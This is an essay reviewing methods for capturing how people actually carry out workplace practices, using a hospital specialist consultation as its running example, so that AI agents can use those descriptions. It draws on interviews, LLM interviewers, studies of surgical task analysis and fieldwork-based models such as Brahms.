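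Prepared tasks have also supplied rules for a working AI system. Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build AI Agents by Augmenting LLMs*, interviewed two experts at the engineering company Siemens for 60 to 90 minutes each about how to chart simulation results. They asked the experts to walk through their usual process and gave them example tasks. The researchers turned answers that were clear enough into program code, such as the rule to check first whether the results have settled down, and put judgements about design into the agent's written instructions. The finished agent scored an average of 2.60 on a scale from 0 to 3, against 0.85 for a version without the experts' knowledge. So a few hours of interviews can greatly improve an agent. But charting is largely solitary work with a visible product, and interviews with two people can't show what the members of a whole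 department expect of each other.

A repertory grid helps people describe distinctions they make without naming them. The psychologist George Kelly introduced it in the 1950s, and builders of expert systems, an early kind of AI based on specialists' rules, took it up in the 1980s. The interviewer collects a set of cases, picks three, and asks how two of them are alike and different from the third. The answer gives the two ends of a scale, and the interviewee places all the other cases on it. The interviewer then repeats the question with another three.

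Suppose a senior doctor compares three recent consultations. She phoned a neurologist on Monday, booked a cardiologist through the scheduling system on Tuesday, and phoned a surgeon on Friday. She says Monday and Friday were alike because she had worked with both specialists before, whereas she knew nobody in cardiology. Her comparison gives a scale from "I know the specialist" to "I don't know the specialist", which no field in the template would have prompted. If she then places twenty more cases on the scale and nearly all her phone calls fall at the "I know the specialist" end, knowing the specialist may be a condition of the workaround. A specialist sorting the same cases might produce a different scale, such as whether the call came during an appointment. The grid shows how people see their cases, so the compiler still has to check whether they act on the distinction.

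### Finding the condition behind an exception

People often explain exceptions by saying "It depends." In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) propose a method for finding out what it depends on, called O-I-B-A-R (OPEN, IS, BUT, ACTION, RESULT). They argue that organisations write down when to do something but rarely record when doing it went wrong, so an AI system receives the rule without its limits. The following example applies the method to the senior doctor's telephone call, with an invented failure.

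**OPEN** states a judgement that could turn out wrong and the setting in which it applies. For example, the judgement could be "When an acute but stable patient needs a second opinion, a senior doctor should telephone a specialist", and the setting could be this emergency department on weekdays. A topic alone, such as "Consultations", is not usable because it cannot turn out wrong.

**IS** gives a condition under which the judgement holds. Here, a specialist is on duty and the patient could get worse, and calling gets the patient seen quickly.

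**BUT** describes a real occasion when the judgement failed under that condition. In one case, a senior doctor phoned a neurologist, who left her clinic at once. Her next patient, who had come because his seizures were becoming more frequent, waited an hour and had a seizure in the waiting room.

The failure must not be the mere opposite of IS. "It doesn't work when no specialist is on duty" is true but adds nothing. If V stands for the set of relevant variables in a statement, Li and Zhao look for

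V(BUT) \ V(IS) ≠ ∅

which means that BUT includes at least one variable that IS lacks. This is a rough filter, since any irrelevant detail would pass it. The variable also has to help explain why the result changed.

The interviewer next compares the failure with a success and looks for the fewest variables that explain the difference, ideally just one. On a successful Monday, the caller, the specialist and the kind of acute patient were the same, but the neurologist's next patient had come for a routine check and could safely wait longer than the next patient on Thursday. If Thursday's call had also come from a junior doctor at night, three things would have differed, and the interviewer would need other cases to separate their effects.

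The doctor then restates the failure as a mistake of judgement: "We misjudged how long the next patient could wait." Restating it as "We shouldn't have telephoned" would lead the hospital to ban a practice that usually works. The doctor's version raises a question to settle before the next call: "Can the specialist's next patient safely wait?" Li and Zhao call this a suspension, which marks a variable that is known to matter but whose value in the present case is still unknown. The interviewer also gives the variable a short name that people in the department would recognise, such as "safe waiting time".

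**ACTION** is what happens once somebody has answered the question or made an explicit assumption. An agent could look for the answer in the schedule and, if it isn't there, ask the specialist. If the answer requires clinical judgement, the agent leaves it to a doctor. The doctor's job is then much clearer than it would be if the agent were told to "refer complex cases to a human".

**RESULT** records what happened next. If the next patient waits without harm, the result supports the rule. If a patient everyone thought could wait an hour gets worse after forty minutes, the variable was right but the limit was wrong. If the next patient can wait but the specialist refuses to come because she has never met the caller, safe waiting time cannot explain the failure. The interviewer then adds whether the specialist has met the caller as a candidate variable and looks for a new pair of cases.

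In the template, the result belongs in the condition of a norm or strategy. For example, the strategy "a senior doctor telephones a specialist when a patient needs a diagnosis" gains the words "and the specialist's next patient can safely wait". The senior doctor in the scenario by Larsen and colleagues already considers something like this when choosing whom to call, and the method gives him a way to say so. The method helps little with purposes or counts-as rules.

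Li and Zhao also explain what to do when an interviewee gets stuck:

- If someone states a rule fluently but cannot recall a failure, the setting is probably too broad and needs narrowing.
- If someone has many stories of failure but no rule, the interviewer works backwards to the conditions for success.
- If the answer is still "It depends", the interviewer asks which fact would decide the case.

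They also offer a guide to when to stop. If T cases in a row reveal no new variable, then with confidence 1 − δ the chance that the next case will reveal one is at most 1 − δ^(1/T). After 30 such cases, at 95% confidence, that chance could still be as high as 9.5%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the mix of cases doesn't change, and it fails if staff keep quiet about what went wrong. Thirty cases could easily include no example of an exception that happens once a year.

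O-I-B-A-R is a proposal, and Li and Zhao report no trial of it in an organisation. They use a short program to confirm that, logically, a system that records only whether the IS condition holds cannot tell a known exception from a case where somebody still needs to ask a question. They list five hypotheses for others to test, including that rules with failures and questions attached will lead to fewer wrong actions in borderline cases. They also describe results that would count against the method, such as analysts being unable to agree on the variables or a fixed checklist working as well.

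Most parts of this method are older. The critical decision method uses incidents, and in 1970 the computer scientist Patrick Winston taught a program concepts by showing it near misses, examples that just failed to qualify. Winston could construct his examples, but a hospital can only use the failures that happen. There may be no matching success, and the doctor's explanation may be a guess. Variables can also work in combination. If calls from junior doctors fail only at night, comparing two night-time cases will show that seniority matters but not that it matters only at night. Li and Zhao accept that failures need not have a single cause and treat the one-variable rule as a target for the analysis. The method takes little enough effort that a compiler could try it on a few important rules, provided they treat each variable it identifies as something to check.

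### Interviews run by LLMs

Twelve hours of interviews for one short operation is a lot of work, and a hospital has hundreds of practices. An LLM could conduct many interviews at once. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini et al., 2025) tested an LLM interviewer on simulated companies. Knowledge of a database table's columns was scattered among the staff, and the agent had to reconstruct the table's description. It asked an employee a question, updated its draft, scored the draft from 0 to 10 and listed the gaps. Then it either continued with that employee or moved to someone else. It started with junior employees, but if anyone named a colleague who might know more, that colleague went to the top of its list.

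In each company, one employee began with all the facts, and the simulation spread them to others much as a disease spreads. Zuin and colleagues ran 864 simulations, varying the number of employees from 20 to 200, the depth of the hierarchy, the number of informal contacts and other settings. The agent achieved what they call full-knowledge recall in 820 of them, or 94.9%. In companies of 200, it reached the employee who knew everything only 14% of the time, so it mostly pieced the description together from employees who each knew part of it.

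The 94.9% success rate includes every run whose final description mentioned all the columns, whether or not it explained them correctly. On a scale from 1 to 5, an automatic judge gave the descriptions 4.37 for faithfulness to the original but only 2.65 for coherence.

The simulated staff also made the job much easier than it would be in a hospital. Each was an LLM with a written background containing the facts its character knew and some of what the character's contacts knew. This knowledge wasn't tacit in the ordinary sense, because somebody had already put it into words. A real senior doctor may not realise that she chooses specialists by acquaintance, may misremember last week, and may not want to admit to a workaround. In the largest companies, the agent approached staff about 36 times per run, including repeat visits, and real staff would have to find time for this. Each table also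 had one correct description, whereas a junior doctor and a specialist can honestly disagree about what a telephone call means. Zuin and colleagues have begun using the agent with real employees at their company, Kunumi, and mention better documentation as a preliminary result, but give no figures.

*LLMREI* (2025) used real people, but with a similar limitation. Its LLM interviewed students about what a new software system should do, and the students played stakeholders (people who would use the system or be affected by it) in scenarios they had just read. This can show whether the LLM avoids common interviewing mistakes, but not whether it can draw out knowledge that nobody has written down.

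Guven and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human interviewer or a small LLM. The students described a time when they needed help with their studies and got it, and a time when they needed help but did not ask. An interviewer would want similar accounts from a junior doctor. Typical interviews lasted about 28 minutes in both groups, but the LLM asked an average of 31 questions and the humans asked 14, mainly because the LLM took 3 seconds to write a question and the humans took 39. The LLM collected 65% more text. Raters scored the answers for specific detail at 3.6 out of 5 with the LLM and 3.8 with the humans, but the study was too small to rule out a human advantage of about 0.7 points.

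Five of the twenty students interviewed by the LLM skipped a total of 22 questions, while no student interviewed by a human skipped any. The researchers could not tell whether students found it easier to refuse a machine or the LLM's follow-up questions had become repetitive. This could matter a lot when describing a practice, because people may skip the questions about workarounds. Using text chat probably also put the human interviewers at a disadvantage, because they could not build trust as they would face to face.

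In *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs*, Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026) had an LLM interview 246 people with workplace experience, 24 of them in healthcare, about how they and their employers use LLMs. After each answer, the system estimated the person's expertise and adjusted the difficulty of the next question. Its final estimate matched the person's own rating in 78.9% of cases, and participants rated the interviews highly. Adjusting to expertise could work poorly in a study of social practices, because a patient or a new nurse may know little medicine but a lot about what doctors expect of them, and simple questions might not bring that out.

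*AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the task of describing a practice. An LLM held spoken interviews of 10 to 15 minutes with software professionals and students in Brazil, half about how they restructure program code and half about how they use AI in managing projects. Of the 66 people who completed the process, 60 rated it positively, but 19 complained of generic questions, 19 of limited sensitivity to their answers, and 18 of too little depth. The researchers received summaries written by the LLM and did not check them against the full conversations. Neither trial compared people's answers with what they did at work, so both show that workers will talk to an LLM, but not that the resulting descriptions are accurate.

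More talk doesn't guarantee the right content either. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive follow-up questions in interviews, across 46 people and 25 decisions. The adaptive questions helped an LLM infer people's personalities but not predict their decisions. An interviewer who wants to know when a doctor calls a specialist therefore has to ask about that decision directly. LLMs can also leave gaps in the questions they write. In *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025), their questions were broadly comparable to those written by people, but one about potential partners missed a crucial dimension that an expert would have included.

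A hospital can test an LLM interviewer before using it with staff. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes giving an LLM the interviewee's side of existing expert interviews and comparing the approach it chooses at each point with the human interviewer's. A dozen recorded interviews from one department would be enough to try this.

Li and Zhao suggest that the LLM should propose counterexamples, ask for missing details and identify when a story mixes several variables, while people supply the rules, confirm the incidents and interpret the results. They divide the work this way because a fluent model can invent a plausible rule that nobody in the organisation follows. In the emergency department, the LLM could ask every doctor about their last three consultations and draft the template. A human interviewer could then show the specialists the draft and ask what the calls mean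 to them.

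## What people leave out when they describe their work

Even a good interviewer, human or LLM, collects only what people can put into words. Dignum expects this to be enough, because in his experience people describe the components of their practices easily and precisely. Research on experts gives good reason to doubt that such descriptions are precise. But nearly all of that research concerns individual skill, while a practice description is largely about what people expect of each other.

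### Knowing something without being able to explain it

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how she does it, and she may even have a completely wrong idea of how.

According to Polanyi, people doing any skilled activity attend to the whole performance and rely on many smaller things that contribute to it. They can describe what they attend to, but they are unsure or unaware of what they only rely on. Watching themselves more closely while they work doesn't help, because it disrupts the work, as when a player looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke.

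When a senior doctor calls a specialist, she is focused on getting her patient seen. She may use the specialist's tone of voice to decide whether to press the request. If an interviewer asked her about the call, she would probably mention the patient's condition but not the tone.

Polanyi allowed that such knowledge might be uncovered. He cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People learned to expect the shock after those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Once they knew which syllables mattered, they could easily notice them. He also mentions that British police had witnesses look through a file of 550 facial features and pick out the eyes, lips and chin closest to those they remembered. An interviewer may likewise learn more by offering possibilities ("Does it matter whether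 you know the specialist?") than by asking for a description.

### How much surgeons leave out

Polanyi's argument gives no idea of how much people will omit. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, measured it by filming three surgeons as they taught a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. Their department regarded all three as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then reviewed the recordings and questioned each surgeon about the decisions involved. From these interviews, the researchers compiled a list of 26 essential steps and 16 decision points, and counted how many of them each surgeon had mentioned while teaching. (The paper also gives the number of decision points as 14, but its appendix lists 16.)

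*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a similar study of three experts teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. This time, three additional surgeons gave interviews for the 46-step reference list. The table shows how much the experts left out while teaching, as a range across the three surgeons for colonoscopy and as an average for cricothyrotomy.

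| Type of knowledge | Left out, colonoscopy | Left out, cricothyrotomy |
|---|---|---|
| What to do | 39–54% | 51% |
| How to do it | 50–74% | 87% |
| Decisions | 57–75% | 73% |
| Clinical knowledge | Not a separate category | 71% |

The cricothyrotomy experts covered about 40% of the steps while teaching, judging by the averages in the table, and 44% when they later described the operation from memory in an interview, before any prompting. Teachers may skip a step because the learner can see it or because they are busy operating, but these are unlikely to be the main reasons, since an unhurried interview made little difference. Sullivan and colleagues think that with long practice the steps blend together and become automatic, until the expert no longer has conscious access to them.

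Prompting the cricothyrotomy experts with specific questions helped more, raising their average from 20 of the 46 steps to 31. They still left out about a third on average, so a compiler needs to interview several experts. If experts forgot steps independently, three prompted interviews would together miss only about 4%. Colleagues with similar training probably forget many of the same steps, so the true figure is likely to be higher. The reference lists have the same weakness, because a step that none of the surgeons mentioned never got onto the list and couldn't be counted as an omission.

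In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of asking trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. Four surgeons worked from memory and omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Five had instruments and visual aids in front of them, which made their accounts more complete. One, chosen at random, had a structured interview, and the resulting account was about 70% more complete and accurate than those from the other methods. The result favours structured questions over asking more people, but because only one surgeon had the structured interview, the effect of the method cannot be separated from that of the surgeon.

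Experts can describe some very fine details of their work while doing it or reviewing a recording of it. For *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* (2015), Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues asked 20 specialists to talk through colonoscopies as they performed them, then went over the recordings with nine of them. One explained that when the picture on the screen stops matching the instrument's movement, the instrument must be forming a loop. Another described feeling a "clunk" as the instrument straightened. Polanyi expected people to rely on small cues like these without being able to name them. Zupanc and colleagues did not measure how much the specialists still left out.

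Teaching the steps that experts leave out appears to help surgical trainees. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, pooled trials of training based on structured interviews with experts. Surgical trainees who received it scored 1.36 standard deviations higher on knowledge of the procedure than those taught conventionally, and 2.06 higher on technique. These differences are very large, but each result comes from only four trials, and the new training often used a new format, such as an app, which may also have helped. Two trials with medical students found no improvement in technique, so a fuller account may be most useful to people who already know the basics.

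### Teachers' explanations and teachers' replies

A researcher can try to infer what experts know from what they do, instead of asking them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches in maths tutoring. Its material comes from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which collected 700 online exchanges in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake. Each exchange includes a novice tutor's original reply and a new one from an experienced teacher.

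Wang and colleagues also worked with four teachers to describe how they choose a reply. Two rewrote novices' replies and met a researcher every week to discuss what they had noticed, how they wanted to react, and why. The other two tested the resulting model, which has three steps: infer the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as "careless" for the error or "provide a hint" for the strategy.

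Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the exchanges to GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, and asked it to extract the thinking of expert teachers as guidance. Typical guidance had eight steps, including identifying the mistake, acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. GPT-4o then replied to the mistakes in 122 other exchanges, using either the extracted guidance, the teachers' three-step model or no guidance. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Compared with no guidance, the teachers' model raised the average score by 0.470 points and the extracted guidance raised it by 0.716.

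The researchers also ran an experiment with 456 people who had never tutored maths. Each replied to five mistakes after reading one set of guidance or none. On usefulness and caring, novices without guidance scored an average of 0.843 points below the experts, and those given the teachers' model scored 0.429 points below. Novices given the guidance from the exchanges scored 0.088 points above the experts, though the margin of error means they could still have been slightly worse.

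Cho and colleagues conclude that experts struggle to articulate what they know, as Polanyi argued. Their results support this less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Compared with the teachers' model, the guidance from the exchanges improved caring by 0.448 points in GPT-4o's replies and by 0.818 in the novices' replies, but neither test established a gain in usefulness. The guidance makes praise a separate step near the start and again at the end, while in the teachers' model "encourage the student" is one of eleven strategies. About 60% of the replies that novices wrote with this guidance opened with a phrase like "Good try". The teachers evidently knew that encouragement matters, since they included it in their model, but they gave it less prominence.

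Another of the paper's tests supports this. When GPT-4o used general tutoring advice from two American colleges, its replies scored about as well overall as when it used the guidance from the exchanges. People had therefore already written down much of what raised the scores. The exchanges did add something specific to maths, because replies based on them scored 0.404 and 0.603 points higher for usefulness than replies based on the two pages of advice.

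Interviews can also produce a better model than the teachers' one, which lists the possible strategies but not which one suits which error. In the study by Wang and colleagues, human raters gave replies from GPT-4, an older model, an average score of 0.51 without the three steps, 0.83 when an expert had chosen the options for each case, and 0.26 when the options were random. Knowing which option to choose was clearly valuable, and an interviewer could have asked the teachers about it. Cho and colleagues tested only this interview-based model, so they can't show what a better set of interviews would have missed.

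GPT-4o did the main scoring, so the scores need some caution. Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies as a check. Their rankings agreed well with GPT-4o's on caring (a correlation of 0.79) but only moderately on usefulness (0.54). The main result held when a different LLM did the scoring, and the pattern was largely similar when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the whole process. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, the teachers' model worked better.

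The study is still good evidence that a capable LLM can turn records of expert behaviour into guidance that people can use after reading it for a few minutes. The number of examples matters, because guidance based on one to three exchanges gave unstable results. Forcing the guidance into three steps lowered the score slightly, which is a reason to collect a full account before fitting it to a template. But the tutoring took place in text chat, which recorded every word, whereas a doctor's telephone call may not be recorded at all.

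### What people can probably report, field by field

The omission rates from surgery don't transfer directly to descriptions of social practices, because only one of the 26 colonoscopy steps, obtaining the patient's consent, mainly involves dealing with another person. Most of the others involve moving an instrument or inspecting the bowel. Polanyi's distinction is a better guide. People should report a field well if they have to attend to it to take part, and badly if they only rely on it.

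By this test, roles, actors, places and resources should be easy to describe, because a doctor who needs a specialist has to think about who is on duty and where. Purposes should be easy too, as should start and end conditions that are visible events, such as a patient's arrival. A start condition such as "the patient looks ill" is harder, because recognising it is like recognising a face.

The stages of a plan pattern are much broader than the steps of an operation, so a doctor is unlikely to forget that the check-up comes before the second opinion. The list of possible actions is more detailed, so it will probably have gaps like those in the surgeons' accounts. Competences are less of a problem because the template records only that somebody has a skill, not how it works. A doctor who can't explain how a neurologist recognises a stroke can still say that neurologists have that skill.

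Norms and strategies each include an action and a condition for taking it. People can probably state the action easily ("senior doctors phone the specialist"), but judging when to take it is a decision, and decisions were among the things surgeons omitted most. Breaking a norm may provoke a sanction, which draws attention to the rule, but people may never have a similar reason to notice a strategy.

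Counts-as rules are likely to be among the hardest fields to fill in. Polanyi observes that speakers attend to what their words mean, not to the words themselves. Similarly, a specialist hears a senior doctor's call as a request and may never have thought about the rule that makes it one. Affordances are similar, because people seldom think about what a telephone lets them do until it stops working. Doctors can name their values, but deciding which value should take priority in a particular case is a judgement much like the ones surgeons left out.

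Part of what Dignum claims is therefore still plausible. People may easily describe the roles, places, purposes, main stages and best-known norms of their practices, but it is much less plausible that they describe the conditions precisely. Dignum's claim is about people who are asked for specific components, so the cricothyrotomy experts' 66% with prompting is a fairer comparison than their 44% without it. But an account missing a third of its content is not precise, and getting one is not always easy. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that analysing a single procedure took them about 30 hours.

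No study appears to have tested the claim directly by asking people for the components of a social practice and counting what they left out. Pfandler and colleagues came close when they asked surgical teams about coordination, but they did not measure omissions. A hospital could test this by interviewing several doctors about every component, watching a few dozen consultations, and recording which components the doctors had described incompletely. Without such a test, a compiler who hears "senior doctors phone the specialist" should assume that a condition is missing and ask when senior doctors don't phone.

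## Watching and recording people at work

An observer can often find the condition that a doctor leaves out when explaining a practice. If senior doctors sometimes telephone specialists and sometimes file requests, someone who has watched both can compare the cases and ask what made the difference. But observation takes much longer than interviewing, and people may behave differently with a stranger in the room.

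### Choosing shifts and taking notes

An observer can follow a person, follow a case or stay in one place. Shadowing a senior doctor for a shift shows how consultations compete with her other work. Following a patient from arrival to treatment plan shows how work passes between roles. Sitting near the secretary's desk shows who comes to ask for what. A study of an emergency department needs some of each, because an observer who only shadows doctors will miss the scheduled patient still waiting down the corridor.

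The shifts observed should differ in ways that could change the practice, such as day and night, busy and quiet, or with and without a senior doctor on duty. Watching a second hospital helps distinguish the practice from one team's habits.

For each instance, the observer notes what started it, who took part, which objects they used, what order things happened in and how it ended. Repairs and reprimands deserve special attention. A repair is an attempt to put right a mistake or misunderstanding, and it reveals what somebody had expected. A reprimand is a sanction, so it points to a norm. Notes on part of one consultation might look like this (the example is invented):

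| Time | What happened | Possible field | Question for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.05 | A nurse tells the doctor that a patient's headache is worse | Start condition | Would you have called without hearing this? |
| 14.07 | The doctor opens the neurology schedule, closes it and picks up the telephone | Strategy | What did you see in the schedule? |
| 14.09 | The neurologist asks, "Has he had a scan?" The doctor apologises and orders one | Plan pattern (repair) | Does the scan always come before the call? |
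| 14.20 | The secretary tells the doctor, "You could have warned me" | Norm (reprimand) | Who should hear about a delay, and when? |

The observer asks these questions soon afterwards, preferably during the same shift and out of colleagues' hearing. "What was going on when you closed the schedule?" is a better question than "Why didn't you use the system?", which sounds like an accusation. The notes should also separate events from interpretations. For example, the observer can record that the secretary sighed and mark "the secretary disapproved" as a guess to check.

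A doctor who normally telephones may file a formal request because an observer is present, so the notes miss the workaround. Staying for many shifts helps, since staff get used to the observer and have patients to deal with. The hospital can also compare the number of formal requests on observed shifts with the number on similar shifts without an observer. Clearly more requests on observed shifts would suggest that staff were following the rules because they were being watched. This check works only for behaviour that leaves a record.

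### How many occasions are enough

The number depends on how rare the variations are. If a variation occurs on a proportion p of occasions, and the occasions are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n occasions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An observer who wants a 95% chance of seeing a variation in a practice at least once needs to watch 14 occasions if it occurs one time in five, 59 if one time in twenty, and 299 if one time in a hundred. Seeing it once is seldom enough to work out the condition under which it occurs. These figures are also correct only if occasions are independent, and real ones are not. For example, thirty consultations by the same senior doctor are mainly evidence about that doctor.

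To decide when to stop, the observer can count what each shift adds to the template, such as a new role, a new branch in the plan pattern or a new exception. When several shifts in a row add nothing, more shifts of the same kind will probably add little. Weekday mornings are no evidence about nights, though, so the observer should try other kinds of shift before stopping. A few dozen consultations spread over varied shifts should be enough to record the main stages and the common workarounds, but the observer will have to ask people to recall exceptions that happen once a year.

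### Plans as resources, and repair by storytelling

Fieldwork has long shown that people do not simply follow written procedures. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that a plan is a resource for action and does not determine it in detail. One of her examples is a canoeist who plans a route through rapids. The plan helps the canoeist get into a good position, but handling the canoe in the current depends on skills and reactions that the plan does not contain.

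Christensen and Hildebrandt (2017), in *Modelling Cooperative Work at a Medical Department*, say that some readers misrepresent Suchman by taking her to mean that plans hardly matter. They point out that formal plans work well for routine cases, give people something to modify when a case is unusual, and can help colleagues see how their jobs depend on each other. The senior doctor who telephones a specialist may be modifying the formal procedure in this way, since she knows what a request must achieve and finds a quicker way to achieve it.

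Julian Orr, another anthropologist, studied technicians who repaired photocopiers. According to Li and Zhao's summary of his work, the technicians diagnosed faults by improvising and by telling each other "war stories", which preserved cases that the official documentation left out. An observer in a hospital should therefore spend time in the staff room as well as on the ward, because stories can reveal exceptions too rare to see in any practical amount of watching. Although a story is evidence that an exception exists, it is poor evidence of how often the exception occurs, because people retell stories partly for being unusual or entertaining.

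### A thousand hours in Australian emergency departments

In *Practising Knowing*, Manidis and Scheeres draw on a much larger study than any of the hospital models described so far. Between 2006 and 2010, researchers spent about 1,000 hours observing five Australian emergency departments. They recorded and transcribed 82 consultations between patients and staff, and held 150 interviews with clinicians, managers and administrators. The recordings captured exact words, the observers saw movements and objects, and the interviews let staff comment on their work.

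One of the patients, a 95-year-old woman, arrived at 10 a.m. with pain in her upper abdomen. By 4:20 p.m., staff had asked her about allergies ten times. One nurse was in the room when a doctor asked, then asked again herself. A manual might include an instruction to check for allergies but would be unlikely to mention ten checks, and most of them would look wasteful to an agent designed to save time.

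Manidis and Scheeres explain that protocols make each nurse and doctor responsible for their own knowledge of the patient, so repeating a question is a safety check. But in one case, they attribute the repetition to a nurse who had apparently forgotten the answer and asked again within two minutes. An observer would see the same behaviour in both cases. An AI agent that displayed the recorded answer to stop the repetition would help the forgetful nurse but might weaken the safety check.

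The transcripts also include a clear repair. A nurse told the patient she could not eat because she had pain in her abdomen, and she replied that she had none. He asked whether she had had pain there earlier that day. She said she had, and he explained that there might be a blockage. Manidis and Scheeres interpret such exchanges as a way for staff to update what they know while appearing to know it already, as patients expect of experts. A practice description should include this expectation, which staff might not think to mention in an interview. But the interpretation rests on close reading of conversations, and another analyst might see only a busy nurse correcting himself.

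### From fieldwork to a model in a Danish hospital

Christensen and Hildebrandt turned their observations into a formal model. They spent six months studying a department of nuclear medicine, where staff inject patients with small amounts of radioactive material and scan them. The department had 125 permanent healthcare staff and carried out about 60,000 investigations a year. The researchers followed the work from the secretaries to the laboratories and scanners, and held 12 interviews. They then built the model with staff in a workshop.

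The model consists of activities, the roles responsible for them, and rules that connect them. It leaves open any order of work that the rules do not exclude. The two main kinds of rule are easy to confuse:

- A **condition** means that one activity cannot happen until another has happened. Staff cannot inject a tracer until they have checked the dose.
- A **response** means that once one activity has happened, another must eventually follow. After the laboratory has synthesised a tracer, somebody must check its quality.

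An observer who has often seen one activity follow another still has to ask which of the two rules applies, if either does. Staff can also test the rules by acting out the model on a computer, each playing a role. The disagreements in this department were about emphasis rather than fundamentals.

The model omits how quickly the tracers decay. A common one loses half its radioactivity in 110 minutes, and nearly a third in an hour. Christensen and Hildebrandt defend such omissions because too much detail overwhelms people, and they judge a model by its usefulness rather than its accuracy. This is reasonable for a model that trained staff will discuss, but the same omissions can be dangerous if an agent uses the model as instructions. For example, an agent that rearranged appointments would not account for a prepared dose losing strength.

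The paper doesn't report testing the model against later patients' visits, and Hildebrandt helped create the software. The paper is better evidence that staff and researchers can build such a model together than that the model is correct.

### Turning observations into rules with Brahms

Brahms is a programming language for simulating work as people actually do it. Clancey, Sachs and colleagues, who describe it in *Brahms* (1998), developed it partly at the American telephone company NYNEX. In their example of a faxed order, a model of the work process might show that the order goes from one office to another, while a model of the work practice also shows who picks up the fax, when, and whose desk it ends up on.

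The modeller first sorts people into groups, by job, workplace or even the tools they use. A person can belong to several groups and inherits the behaviour of each. The modeller then divides the day into activities, such as reading mail or attending a meeting, and writes rules for them called workframes. A workframe for the senior doctor's telephone call might contain:

- **Group:** senior doctors
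- **Preconditions:** the doctor believes that the patient needs a second opinion and that a neurologist is on duty
- **Action:** telephone the neurologist (three minutes)
- **Detectable:** the line is engaged, which interrupts the call
- **Consequence:** the neurologist believes that a patient is waiting

Detectables are facts that a person may notice while acting. Workframes have priorities, so an urgent activity can interrupt another. Separate rules, called thoughtframes, represent the conclusions people draw. Whether a telephone call succeeds in the simulation depends on where both people are and what they are doing when the phone rings.

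The preconditions are beliefs, which an observer cannot see. Clancey and colleagues learned this after their first model showed technicians and their supervisor having coffee from 8.00 to 8.20. An operations specialist at NYNEX objected that the model left out the supervisor handing out the day's jobs. The supervisor assigned these partly according to which technicians he trusted to satisfy a particular customer. The modellers then assumed that a second group of technicians also got their jobs over coffee, but that group read its jobs on a computer. Its supervisor was a fellow technician on temporary assignment, and technicians did not normally tell each other what to do. People who knew the work could correct both the omission and the wrong assumption.

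In another NYNEX office, managers treated orders rejected by a computer system as human errors. Clancey and colleagues found that many were legitimate jobs that the existing forms could not describe. The error rate later fell because staff had switched to a fully manual process to bypass the software. Someone looking only at the error rate could have concluded that the software was working better.

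Dignum criticises Brahms for putting conditions that identify the situation (in the example above, "the patient needs a second opinion") in the same workframe as conditions that an action needs in order to work ("a neurologist is on duty"). If no neurologist is on duty, the whole workframe fails to apply, although the doctor is still in the middle of a consultation and needs an alternative. Brahms agents also do not learn to change their priorities after a failure. Clancey and colleagues compare a Brahms model to a play that helps workers discuss their jobs, and do not expect it to predict a group's behaviour exactly.

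NASA used Brahms to develop working software from observations of flight controllers. *NASA's OCA Mirroring System* (Sierhuis, Clancey and colleagues) describes how the controllers sent files to and from the International Space Station and copied some of them to a replica of its file system on the ground. The networks had different security levels and were not connected, so the controllers carried files between computers on a USB stick. Researchers studied and simulated this work over six months, then simulated it again with software agents doing the copying. A team of three converted the simulated agents into a working system in a month.

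The simulation predicted that the agents would save 93.3% of the time controllers spent copying files. In about five months of use, the agents copied 19,711 files, and controllers had to deal with problems in about 14% of them. Sierhuis and colleagues estimated the real saving at 79.4%. They did not time the controllers, and they assumed that dealing with a problem file takes as long as copying one by hand. The result is still strong evidence that fieldwork can lead to agents that people use every day. But copying files involves few of the mutual expectations found in a medical consultation, so the result may not apply to a hospital ward.

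### Recording work on computers

Software can record far more work than a person with a notebook. It saves small events, such as clicks, keystrokes and window changes, sometimes with screenshots. To get a task description, software first merges the events into actions, so that a dozen keystrokes and a click become "searched for a neurologist". It then divides the day into tasks, which is difficult when a doctor switches between four patients. An LLM can name each task and describe its steps, and comparing many recordings shows which steps stay the same. Finally, the person who did the work corrects the result.

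The doctor in the invented notes opened the neurology schedule, closed it and picked up the telephone. A screen recording would include only the first two actions, so an LLM might reasonably conclude that she had decided against a consultation when she had in fact decided to seek one. To measure such errors, a hospital could place an observer beside some of the people it records and count the steps that the automatic descriptions omit or invent.

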